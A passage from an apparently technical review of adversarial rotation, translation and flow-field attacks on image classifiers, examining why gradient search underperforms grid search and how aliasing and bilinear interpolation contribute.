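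The plots cover at most fifteen pictures, one for each dataset in the main text and four for each in the appendix, and all leave out the vertical shift. A peak in such a two-parameter slice may still have an uphill direction along the missing parameter, in which case gradient ascent would not stop there. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, adds plots of the same two parameters for three more MNIST digits. He relies on Engstrom and colleagues for the finding that gradients fail, and searches instead with evolution strategies, which randomly change the best parameters so far and keep the improvements.

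A second kind of plot covers more pictures in less detail. For 50 random pictures per network, Engstrom and colleagues marked which angles between −30 and 30 degrees cause an error. The bad angles form scattered intervals with correct answers in between. The network might, for instance, misclassify a picture from −24 to −20 degrees and again at 8 and 16 degrees, but nowhere else. Yang and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and several training methods, and the intervals were again scattered, although some training methods gave less fragmented patterns than others.

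Because the intervals are scattered, you can't reliably infer the rest from a few angles. But the scatter alone doesn't mean gradient ascent must fail, since every peak of the loss could still be high enough to cause an error.

The direct test would be to repeat Mądry and colleagues' many-start experiment with rotations and shifts instead of pixel noise, but Engstrom and colleagues don't report doing so. Their plots are good evidence that low peaks exist, but they don't show how many of the failed runs ended on one.

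### How hard did the gradient search try?

The experiment tested one version of gradient ascent, and several of its details could have made it weaker than it needed to be.

The gradient ascent result comes from a single random start, while worst-of-10 tries ten random points. If gradient ascent started from those same ten points and kept the best point it visited, it could not do worse than worst-of-10, because the ten points would be among its candidates. Ten random draws therefore beat gradient ascent partly because they include more starting points. The result is still a fair criticism of gradient ascent as people commonly run it, because the single climb took much more computation than the ten draws.

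The paper also doesn't specify whether each run returned its last point or its best. If the search had kept the best point, including the start, it should have matched a random draw on CIFAR-10 to within chance. The result of 62.7% against 60.9% therefore suggests that each run returned its last point. The released code doesn't settle this, because the settings documented in MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10* list random tries and a grid as ways to choose the rotation and shift, but no gradient option.

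Engstrom and colleagues report only one step size and don't say whether the length of a step depends on how steep the loss is. This could matter a great deal on MNIST. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's score for the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that label. When p is 50%, the slope is −0.5. When p is 99.99%, it is −0.0001, so a step proportional to the gradient is about 5,000 times shorter, other things being equal. A search with such steps would barely move across the flat regions in the MNIST plots. Steps that use only the sign of the gradient avoid this problem, so the flat regions may be an obstacle to this particular search rather than to gradients in general.

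If the steps had a fixed length, they might instead have been too large near a narrow peak. No published run with smaller steps shows whether this was the problem.

An earlier version of the experiment gives some idea of how much such details matter. In the 2017 workshop paper *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues attacked a different MNIST network with the same limits and the same number of gradient steps. A random transformation left the network at 81.9% accuracy, gradient ascent at 63.8%, and a search over a finer grid of 7 × 7 × 100 = 4,900 points at 0.01%, which is about one digit in the whole test set. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy 18 points more than a random transformation did, a slightly larger gap than in the later experiment, but it still failed to fool the network on nearly two thirds of the digits.

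In that paper Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that gradients fail because the problem has so few dimensions, and they planned to try stronger gradient attacks. The later paper repeats the conjecture in milder form and again reports a search with 200 steps. It shows convincingly that this standard method is a poor way to find the worst rotation and shift, but it doesn't test whether a stronger gradient search would do much better.

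### ManiFool, a more careful climb

Kanbak and colleagues built a more careful gradient search, ManiFool, at about the same time, and their results look much better. ManiFool starts from the original image, picks a wrong label, and moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. It stops once the network's label changes. It repeats the search for several of the most probable wrong labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

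The direction of each step is

$$u = -(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\nabla f,$$

where ∇f is the slope of the score difference with respect to every pixel, and J has one column per parameter, listing how fast each pixel changes with it. The product JᵀΔ, with Δ = ∇f, is the plain gradient with respect to the parameters, the same sum over pixels that ordinary gradient ascent uses. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for how strongly each parameter changes the picture. If one degree of rotation changes the picture half as much as one pixel of shift, and the two changes don't overlap, the correction divides the slope for the shift by four times as much as the slope for the angle. The resulting movement is the same whether the program measures angles in degrees or radians, so there is no step size to set separately for each parameter.

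ManiFool also sets the length of each step to whatever lowers the score difference most, and adds a fraction of the previous step as momentum. Kanbak and colleagues say that both additions made the search more accurate and less likely to get stuck, which suggests that the plain version of their method also got stuck in local optima.

On MNIST, ManiFool's transformations were on average only 1% to 9% larger than the smallest ones found by a grid-based search. Engstrom and colleagues argued, however, that with such an uneven loss it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum. They also argued that training on its transformations seemed to protect a network less than training with worst-of-10, which they attributed to the obstacles that any gradient method faces.

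The first objection is too strong for MNIST, where Kanbak and colleagues measured the gap between ManiFool's results and those of a grid search. It is fair for photographs, because they found grid search too slow for larger problems and used only ManiFool on ImageNet. Their ImageNet results therefore don't show how much ManiFool missed. The second objection rests on an indirect comparison, because the two groups trained different networks in different ways.

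The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups of researchers measure failure differently. Suppose the smallest rotation that fools a network on some digit is 28 degrees, and a gradient search finds one at 31. That search is 11% off, a respectable result by Kanbak and colleagues' standard. But if rotations are limited to 30 degrees, the search has found none that fools the network, and Engstrom and colleagues would count the digit as safe. An average over many pictures can also hide a few bad misses among many near-perfect results.

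ManiFool's task is also easier because it has no limit on the angle or the shift. It can continue until the label changes, so a bad route only adds some distance. A search inside a fixed allowed set may reach the limits before the label changes. ManiFool's good results also come from MNIST, where even the plain search of Engstrom and colleagues clearly beat a random draw. A more informative experiment would compare ManiFool with a full grid search on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with the same limits for both.

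### A second group finds the same gap

Yang and colleagues compared a gradient attack with the 775-point grid on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs with 100 labels) and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are their averages for networks trained on transformations that a gradient search had found:

| Dataset | Untouched | Gradient attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.1% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
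| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 65.6% | 37.9% |

The gradient attack lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, while the grid search lowered it by 9 to 31. Two other training methods gave the same pattern. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gradient attack is very weak and gives only a loose upper limit on a network's worst-case accuracy.

This replication is less independent than it looks. The networks had trained against the same kind of attack, so some resistance to it was to be expected. The only settings Yang and colleagues state for their gradient search are the five short steps they use in training. If the attack in the comparison also used these settings, it stayed close to its random start, and its results should be close to those of one random draw. The comparison has no column for a random draw, so readers can't check this.

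Their evidence on the grid is stronger. Their own standard CIFAR-10 network kept only 9.5% accuracy against the 775 points, so the grid's success does not depend on one group's network. They also tried a grid of 7,500 points, with 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle, on nine networks trained with worst-of-10. This lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so the 775-point grid misses a few errors, though far fewer than gradient ascent does. It may miss more on ImageNet, where its shifts are 12 pixels apart. If the grid misses errors, gradient ascent falls short of the worst case by more than the tables show.

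All these classifiers are convolutional networks, and most are small by current standards. Vision transformers, and the vision-language models built on them, may respond differently to a shift of a few pixels. They cut a picture into square patches before processing it, and a shift moves parts of the picture from one patch into the next. The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can't be carried over to these models, particularly since a change of training alone moved the benefit of gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 from negative to 25 points.

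## Why is the loss jagged, and how much is interpolation to blame?

As a picture turns and shifts, the classifier's loss rises and falls many times, and gradient ascent often stops at a low peak. One possible cause is the classifier, whose answer can change when a picture moves by a single pixel. Another is the bilinear sampling that produces the transformed picture and adds changes of its own. The small number of parameters doesn't create peaks, but it may leave a search with few ways around them.

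The cause of the jaggedness affects how well an attack's results apply to the real world. If the peaks in the loss come from the classifier, it would make the same errors on photos from a camera that had moved slightly. If they come from interpolation, the software that transformed the image caused some of the errors, and a better sampler would remove those.

### Strided layers

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the picture and records how well each position matches it. If the picture moves by one pixel, the layer's output moves by one pixel too. A network built only from such layers, with an average over all positions at the end, would give the same answer wherever the object was, apart from effects at the borders. But most convolutional classifiers also have strided layers, which save computation by keeping only every second value in each direction. If a filter responds only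 when an edge is exactly at its centre, a stride of two keeps the response when the edge is on an even column and discards it when the edge is on an odd one. This effect is called aliasing, and it happens because the detail is too fine for the spacing of the samples, so the result depends on where the samples fall.

Zhang (2019) gives an example in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. Max pooling, a common type of strided layer, can keep the larger number in each pair, which turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, every pair contains a 1, so the next layer receives 1, 1, 1, 1 instead.

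Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changes a network's answer. They shrank 1,000 ImageNet photographs to about 100 pixels, placed each on a black square of 224 by 224 pixels, then moved it by one pixel. Both versions contain the same pixel values, so interpolation can't explain a change in label. The top label changed for 11% to 29% of the photographs, depending on the network. Shifting a crop of a full-size photograph by one pixel changed the label in only 5% to 14% of cases, and the label hardly ever changed for photographs that closely resembled training pictures. A rotated photograph with black corners doesn't look much like a training picture either, so the higher figures may be the better guide to parametric attacks.

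The sensitivity increases with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the output of individual layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. They also trained a network without strides on CIFAR-10. It was about as accurate as a similar strided network, at roughly 80%, and shifts didn't affect it at all.

A remedy that takes less computation is to blur each layer's output slightly before discarding values. Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with whole-pixel shifts in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, so neither interpolation nor borders could affect the results. An ordinary network trained without shifted pictures gave the same label to two random shifts of a picture 88.1% of the time. With the widest blur, this rose to 98.1%, which removes 84% of the disagreements. The blurred network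 also did better than an ordinary network trained on shifted pictures when an attacker could choose the worst whole-pixel shift. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where agreement rose from 89.2% to 91.3% for a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

Blurring only partly helps because networks also apply thresholds. Azulay and Weiss illustrate this with a single bright pixel in a dark row. Blurring and then keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the pixel and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next. Both rows add up to 8, so an average over positions would not change. But if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

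### A network without aliasing

Two later designs remove more of the problem. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) changes how the network selects values when it reduces the size of its grid. A stride of two in both directions can keep any of four interleaved grids of values, and the paper's layer keeps the one with the most energy. When the picture moves by a pixel, the same values appear on a different grid, and the layer selects that grid. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) removes aliasing altogether. It replaces the thresholds with quadratic functions, which create only a limited amount of new fine detail, and filters that detail out before each reduction in size.

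Michaeli and colleagues compared the two designs with an ordinary network on ImageNet. They tried every shift in a set on each picture, and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. The shifts wrapped around the borders and used ideal interpolation, which fits a smooth wave through all the pixels and samples that wave at the new positions. Unlike bilinear sampling, this loses practically no detail.

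| Network | Untouched | Whole-pixel shifts | Whole- and half-pixel shifts | Fractional shifts of at most one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| Adaptive grid | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The ordinary network loses 4.3 points of accuracy to shifts of one pixel or less, so its loss must vary a good deal within a single pixel. Whole-pixel shifts don't change the adaptive network's output, but smaller shifts reduce its accuracy by 5.8 points. Its loss therefore repeats with each pixel of shift, including any peaks between whole-pixel shifts.

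Michaeli and colleagues prove that the alias-free network's output doesn't depend on the shift, so its loss is the same for every shift. For wrap-around shifts with ideal interpolation, aliasing in the classifier is therefore enough to explain all of the jaggedness.

That result doesn't extend to rotation, which lowers accuracy more than shifts do. A grid search over shifts alone left the standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for angles alone. Removing aliasing doesn't stop a filter for vertical edges from responding less as the edges tilt. Blurring to reduce aliasing does help a little. Zhang found that it reduced label changes in a ResNet-50 from 6.8% of frames to 5.7% in short clips where a photograph turns slightly from frame to frame. The remaining ups and downs in the loss as the angle changes may reflect what the network has learned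 about tilted objects.

Other evidence also points to the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues used the same sampler and the same three parameters for all their CIFAR-10 networks. Yet gradient ascent clearly beat a random draw on the network trained on pixel noise but not on the standard one. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) offers a possible reason. It compares the gradient at a picture with the gradients at copies that have a little random noise added, scoring 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.64, while one trained on pixel noise scored 0.98. A gradient that stays steady as the picture changes is a better guide to the next few steps. But steadiness can't be the whole explanation, because on MNIST the network trained on pixel noise had the widest gap between gradient ascent and the grid.

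### Few parameters

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that peaks are a more serious obstacle when there are few parameters. At a smooth peak, the loss curves downward in every direction. An angle and two shifts give only three independent directions. If each were equally likely to curve up or down, regardless of the others, one in eight of the points where the slope is zero would be a peak. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the proportion would be one in 2³⁰⁷², so nearly every such point would have a way up. Real curvatures don't follow this assumption, but the comparison shows why a search with more directions may get stuck less easily.

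The results of Mądry and colleagues complicate this argument. Their searches over pixel noise could move in thousands of directions and still ended on many separate peaks, but those peaks were about equally high. So the low-dimension argument also needs an explanation for why the peaks differ more in height when there are only three parameters. One plausible reason is that good pixel changes in one part of the picture can make up for poor ones elsewhere, whereas a single angle applies to the whole picture.

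Pixel noise and rotation also differ in how much they can change each pixel. A common limit on noise for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, while a shift or rotation can turn a black pixel white. The loss can rise and fall more over such a large change, regardless of how many parameters control it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of parameters while keeping the size of the change and the sampler fixed, but nobody seems to have run one. Flow fields come closest, since they use the same bilinear sampler but give every pixel its own displacement.

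### Kinks at pixel lines

The sampler could create obstacles even if the classifier had none. One such obstacle is a kink, an abrupt change of slope, where a source position crosses a row or column of pixels. If three neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the sampled value rises by 0.6 per pixel up to the middle pixel, then falls by 0.3 per pixel.

In a pure horizontal shift, all source positions cross pixel columns together, so all the kinks fall at whole-pixel shifts. A rotation spreads the kinks out because source positions cross rows and columns at different rotation angles. When a 32 by 32 picture turns from −30 to 30 degrees, a source position near the middle of one side travels about 17 pixels, while one near the centre hardly moves.

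Kinks alone are probably a minor problem. Many networks already have a lot of them, because their thresholds also make the slope change abruptly, and gradient ascent on pixel noise still works well.

### Blur that depends on the shift

Bilinear sampling also blurs the picture by an amount that depends on the sub-pixel shift. A whole-pixel shift copies the pixels exactly, while a half-pixel shift averages neighbouring pixels equally, which blurs the picture the most. The picture therefore blurs and sharpens once per pixel as it moves.

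A row of one-pixel stripes, 0, 1, 0, 1, shows how this could trap a search. Sampling at a distance t beyond each pixel, with t between 0 and 1, gives

$$(1-t)\,U_n + t\,U_{n+1},$$

where Uₙ is the brightness of pixel n. The sampled row alternates between t and 1 − t, so its contrast is |1 − 2t|. A quarter-pixel shift halves the contrast, and a half-pixel shift turns the row a uniform grey. At t = 1 the stripes are back at full contrast, with black and white exchanged.

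Suppose the classifier relies on the stripes, so that its loss is 1 minus the contrast. Over shifts from −3 to 3 pixels, the loss then has six equally high peaks, one at each half-pixel. To make one of them the best, add a gentle slope of 0.1 times the shift:

| Shift at the peak | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

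The best peak is at 2.5, but a climb with small steps reaches it only from starting points between 2 and 3. That is one sixth of the range, so a climb from a uniformly random start reaches the worst case one time in six. A climb that starts at 0.7 moves left and stops at 0.5. The blur contributes a slope of 2 per pixel in one direction or the other, which outweighs the slope of 0.1 towards the best peak.

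A single climb reaches a loss of 1.00 on average. Picking the best of ten random shifts, without climbing, also gives about 1.00. The grid of shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3) reaches 1.15, because two of its five points happen to fall on peaks. In this example, interpolation alone makes gradient ascent do worse than a coarse grid, even though the classifier responds smoothly to contrast.

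One-pixel stripes exaggerate the effect, though. If the brightness varies as a smooth wave that repeats every P pixels, a half-pixel shift leaves a fraction cos(π/P) of the wave's contrast. That is 0% for P = 2, 71% for P = 4, 92% for P = 8 and 98% for P = 16. Most of the contrast in a photograph comes from coarser detail, which barely changes, so the blur matters only to the extent that the classifier depends on the finest detail.

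Rotation weakens the effect further. In a pure shift, all the source positions lie at the same fraction of a pixel, so the whole picture blurs and sharpens together. After a rotation of 10 degrees, the source row changes by 0.17 pixels from one column to the next and goes through a full cycle of fractions about every six columns. The picture then has sharp and blurred patches side by side, and a further shift mostly moves these patches. At 1 degree, a cycle takes 57 columns, which is more than the width of a 32-pixel picture, so the picture's overall sharpness still depends on the shift. Ripples from blur should therefore be strongest for small pictures at small angles, unless the classifier relies on only a small part of the picture.

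Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet results show that shifts can lower accuracy without this blur. Their grid used shifts of 0, 12 and 24 pixels in each direction. At these shifts, bilinear sampling copies pixels without averaging them, provided the program computes the source positions exactly. Searching over these shifts alone still lowered the standard network's accuracy from 76.0% to 60.4%. With a black canvas, which keeps the whole photograph in view, the same search lowered it from 73.6% to 28.0%.

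### Slopes from four pixels

A bilinear gradient depends only on the four pixels around each source position, so it can correctly show that a tiny move to the right brightens a pixel even though a move of two pixels would darken it. In the stripe example, every slope changes sign within a pixel.

Jiang and colleagues (a different group from Jiang and Chen) studied the consequences in image alignment, where the right answer is known. They used the middle two thirds of a photograph as the target, moved the sampling window elsewhere, and computed which way the gradient would move it. The correct direction was always back to the centre, but with bilinear sampling many of the computed directions were wrong, particularly in the part of the photograph with the richest texture. This happened at full resolution and got worse when the target was a reduced copy. They show this in plots for example photographs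 but don't report how often the direction was wrong.

They also ran 80 complete alignments, starting from random rotations, stretches and shifts. A sampler whose gradients draw on a wider neighbourhood did clearly better than bilinear sampling, even at full resolution. The difference was largest for natural photographs. Bilinear sampling failed almost completely when the output was eight times smaller than the input.

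The full-resolution results are the relevant ones because rotation and shift attacks keep the picture at its original size. For a traffic-sign classifier with a spatial transformer, the wider sampler lowered the error only from 6.3% to 6.1% at full resolution, but from 15.3% to 10.9% at one eighth of the size.

Alignment also differs from attacking a classifier because its loss compares two images pixel by pixel, and repeated texture creates false matches with any sampler. One-pixel stripes, for instance, line up again after every two pixels of shift. The experiments are good evidence that bilinear gradients poorly predict how the loss changes over larger moves, but they don't show how much this contributes to the jaggedness when the loss comes from a network.

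### How large is the interpolation error?

Researchers who try to prove that a classifier withstands rotations have to limit the interpolation error. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains why. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a different result from rotating it by 30, because the program interpolates twice instead of once. The proof needs a bound E on this difference, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, and the classifier must withstand any pixel noise up to size E.

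The stripes illustrate how large the error can get. Two half-pixel shifts in a row turn them a uniform grey, whereas a single one-pixel shift leaves them at full contrast. Every pixel is then wrong by 0.5, so the L2 error for a 32 by 32 greyscale picture is 0.5 × 32 = 16. Ordinary photographs have less fine detail, so their errors are smaller, but they can still be too large for the proofs. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) considers pictures that a program has scaled and then returned to their original size. On CIFAR-10, the usual method, which averages the classifier's answers over random noise, could not handle such a large error with satisfactory accuracy. The problem persisted at high resolution, although filtering out fine detail beforehand can reduce the error.

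These bounds measure how much interpolation changes the pixels, but gradient ascent depends on whether those changes make the loss rise and fall. A large blur that stays constant as the transform's parameters vary could cause many errors without adding peaks to the loss. A gradient attack that always transforms the original image also avoids the accumulated error that the proofs address.

### Changing the interpolation method

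Michaeli and colleagues tested interpolation more directly by switching to bilinear sampling and measuring the effect on their alias-free network. They surrounded each ImageNet picture with a black border 8 pixels wide and shifted it by up to 8 pixels. The border makes the shift equivalent to a wrap-around shift, which can't affect this network if the interpolation is ideal. The network did lose some accuracy, which must therefore come from bilinear interpolation. On the finest grid, it was still more than 4 points more accurate than the other two designs, despite starting a point behind. Interpolation can evidently cause errors by itself, but aliasing added at least five points to the other networks' drop in accuracy.

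For rotations, *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) compares average and worst-case accuracy on photographs of birds under three interpolation methods: bilinear, nearest-neighbour (which copies the closest pixel) and bicubic (which combines 16 pixels). A network trained on adversarial rotations with bilinear sampling remained more vulnerable to rotations with nearest-neighbour sampling. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) describes the same weakness and reports that training with a mixture of all three methods improved robustness significantly. Some of what a network learns from rotated pictures is evidently specific to the interpolation method used to rotate them. But these comparisons measure how often networks fail, not whether gradient ascent finds the failures more easily with one method than another.

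The only recent experiment that changes the interpolation inside a gradient attack is by Jiang and Chen, and it concerns pixel noise. In their attack, the attacker computes noise on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against others. At each step, the program may first shrink the picture by a random amount and pad it back to its original size. This table shows how often the noise fooled four other ImageNet networks, on average, when the program resized the picture at every step:

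| Resizing | Standard surrogate | Surrogate trained on pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 76.0% |
| Bilinear | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| Bicubic | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Antialiased | 59.2% | 65.0% |

Resizing helps with the standard surrogate and hurts with the other, whichever filter the program uses. The harm is 10.4 points with bilinear resizing but only 5.1 with bicubic. Jiang and Chen attribute the difference to bicubic resizing preserving more fine detail. The choice of filter can therefore change a gradient attack's success by several points. But these results don't show whether another filter would smooth the loss over an angle or a shift, because the attacker never searches over the picture's size, which is random, and the results depend on how well noise transfers between networks.

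No published experiment seems to have changed the interpolation method and then rerun gradient ascent over rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used bilinear sampling for their gradient attacks, so their agreement doesn't show how much the sampler and the classifier each contribute to the failure, and interpolation's share has to be inferred. The evidence that the classifier contributes is stronger, at least for shifts, because ordinary networks change their output even when a shift involves no interpolation, and a network without aliasing removes the problem.

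The missing experiment is to attack an ordinary network and an alias-free one, each with bilinear and ideal interpolation, from the same random starting points. For each of the four combinations, a fine grid search with the same interpolation would show how far gradient ascent fell short. If ideal interpolation narrowed this gap on the ordinary network, the sampler would be part of the cause, and if only the alias-free network narrowed it, the classifier would be. Bicubic sampling would be an easy first substitute for ideal interpolation, since its slopes don't jump at pixel lines and one common version keeps 88% of the contrast of a four-pixel wave at a half-pixel shift, compared with 71% for bilinear. But it also uses 16 pixels instead of 4, so an improvement wouldn't show whether the problem had been kinks, blur or gradients computed from too few pixels.

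## Why do gradients work for flow fields?

Flow-field attacks use the same bilinear sampler as rotation and translation attacks, but gradient searches over flow fields fool ordinary classifiers on nearly every image. Each pixel has its own displacement, so the search can combine thousands of small moves that each raise the loss. The search also only has to find a flow field that fools the classifier, which is easier than finding the worst one. There are too many displacements for a grid search to check how close the result is to the worst case.

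### The stAdv objective

The best-known flow attack is stAdv, by Xiao and colleagues. For every pixel i of the altered picture, it chooses a horizontal displacement Δaᵢ and a vertical displacement Δbᵢ from that pixel to its source position in the original. The attack therefore has 2,048 parameters for a 32 by 32 picture and 178,802 for a 299 by 299 picture, compared with three for rotation and translation.

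The attacker picks a wrong label k in advance and looks for the displacements that minimise

$$\max\Big(\max_{j\neq k} z_j(x') - z_k(x'),\; 0\Big) \;+\; \tau \sum_i \sum_{j\in N(i)} \sqrt{(\Delta a_i-\Delta a_j)^2+(\Delta b_i-\Delta b_j)^2}.$$

The first term is the attack loss, where z_j(x′) is the classifier's score for label j on the altered picture. If the correct label has the highest score, 7, and label k has a score of 4, the attack loss is 3. The loss reaches zero once k's score equals the highest score and then stays there, so making the classifier even more wrong doesn't lower it further. Using scores also avoids the flat regions of the cross-entropy loss.

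The second term is a smoothness penalty. It adds up how much each pixel's displacement differs from those of its neighbours N(i), and the weight τ, usually 0.05, sets how much this matters. With four neighbours per pixel and displacements measured in pixels, the weighted penalty for a 32 by 32 picture works out as follows:

| Flow field | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|
| One inner pixel moves by 1 pixel | 0.4 |
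| An inner block of 10 by 10 pixels moves by 1 pixel | 4 |
| The whole picture rotates by 10 degrees | 35 |
| The whole picture shifts by 3 pixels | 0 |

The penalty is zero for a uniform shift of any size, because all the displacements are equal. It is high for a rotation, because every pair of neighbours has slightly different displacements. The penalty therefore favours small regions that move together.

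Xiao and colleagues minimise the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slopes are changing. A backtracking line search shortens any step that doesn't lower the objective enough. This prevents the overshooting that may have weakened Engstrom and colleagues' rotation attack, so the two attacks differ in their optimisers as well as their number of parameters.

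### Success rates and visibility

On CIFAR-10, stAdv succeeded on 99.56% of images against a ResNet-32 and on 98.84% against a wide ResNet-34, which has about a hundred times as many weights. Against a ResNet-32 trained on adversarial pixel noise, stAdv succeeded 49.19% of the time, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong optimisation attack on pixels, reached 21.4%. The comparison favours stAdv because the pixel attack had to stay within a noise limit that the network had trained against, whereas stAdv has no fixed limit.

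Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, wrote their own version of stAdv and found the opposite ranking:

| Network trained on pixel noise | Source | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Xiao and colleagues | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | Xiao and colleagues | 13.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Aydin and colleagues | 68% | 27% |

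Their version worked on ordinary networks, with 97.3% success on CIFAR-10, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. The two groups used different networks and attack settings, and whether stAdv beats pixel attacks on hardened networks evidently depends on such details.

The penalty makes altered pictures look natural at a glance, but people can often tell them from the originals when they look more closely. Xiao and colleagues showed people an original and an altered picture side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered picture 47.01% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. Aydin and colleagues set no time limit and asked whether the second picture was the same as the first or slightly distorted. People answered "the same" for 50.51% of stAdv pictures, compared with 87.01% of identical pairs. In *SSTA* (Liu,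 Zhou and colleagues, 2024), people had 100 seconds and could zoom in, and they picked out more than 90% of the stAdv pictures.

### Thousands of directions

The cancellation between pixels that weakens the slope for an angle or a shift doesn't occur with a flow field, because each pixel's contribution belongs to its own parameters:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta a_i} = c_i\,\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial a_i},$$

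where cᵢ is the classifier's slope at pixel i and Sᵢ is the sampled value. The vertical slope has the same form.

In the earlier two-pixel example, moving the inner pixel's source to the right raises the loss by 0.8 per pixel, and moving the outer pixel's source to the left raises it by 0.2 per pixel. If each source moves 0.1 pixels in its better direction, the loss rises by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. A shift of 0.1 pixels to the right moves both sources the same way, so it raises the loss by only 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

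A flow field's advantage over a horizontal shift grows with the number of pixels. If the pixels of a 1,024-pixel greyscale image all contributed equally but with random signs, a shift would gain on average about a fortieth as much as a flow field with the same largest displacement. Pixel noise benefits from the same effect.

### Short moves

Flow attacks can also succeed with much shorter moves than rotations need. A large rotation carries the outer pixels across several rows and columns, with a kink at each one. A horizontal move that stays between two columns crosses no kinks, so the sampling slope stays the same throughout, though the classifier's slope may still change.

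Moving a sampling point by half a pixel can change a pixel's value a lot. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8, the value sampled halfway between them is 0.5, so the move changes the pixel by 0.3, nearly ten times the common noise limit of 8/255. A small flow field therefore acts much like pixel noise, on which gradient ascent works well, but it changes the image only where neighbouring pixels differ, and the changes there can be large.

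Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, measured how short the moves can be. Their attack starts from the untouched picture and computes g, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. This is negative while the correct label leads. ADef treats g as a linear function of the displacements and computes the smallest flow field, in the least-squares sense, that would raise it to zero:

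$$d = -\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g,$$

where d lists all the displacements and ∇g lists the slopes of g with respect to them.

Suppose the slopes in the two-pixel example are slopes of g, and g is −0.3. The slopes are 0.8 and 0.2 for the inner pixel and −0.2 and −0.05 for the outer one, and their squares sum to 0.7225. Multiplying each slope by 0.3/0.7225, or about 0.415, moves the inner pixel's source 0.33 pixels right and 0.08 down, and the outer pixel's source 0.08 left and 0.02 up. The linear estimate is accurate only for small moves, so ADef repeats the step on the deformed picture until the label changes. It also smooths the flow field and can try several wrong labels, using the one that needs the smallest field.

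The attack took four to seven rounds on average. Alaifari and colleagues counted it as a success if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels in total:

| Network | Pictures | Success | Largest displacement, average | Largest change of a pixel value, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network A | MNIST | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 0.75 |
| Small network B | MNIST | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
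| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, even the pixel that moved furthest typically moved only about 0.6 pixels, so most of the search took place where the bilinear slopes are reliable. But each round resamples the previous round's image, so some of the errors may come from accumulated blur.

Another experiment with ADef varied the width of the smoothing filter. A wider filter forces nearby pixels to move together, which leaves fewer independent directions and so effectively fewer parameters. On Inception-v3, the attack's success rate fell from 99.12% without smoothing to 86.66% with a filter width (standard deviation) of 4 pixels, and to 67.54% with a width of 8. The average largest displacement among successful attacks rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels.

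This fits the idea that many independent directions make the search easier. But smooth flow fields are a subset of all flow fields, so they may produce fewer adversarial pictures. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to find the worst smooth field by another method and measure how far ADef fell short of it.

### Local rearrangement

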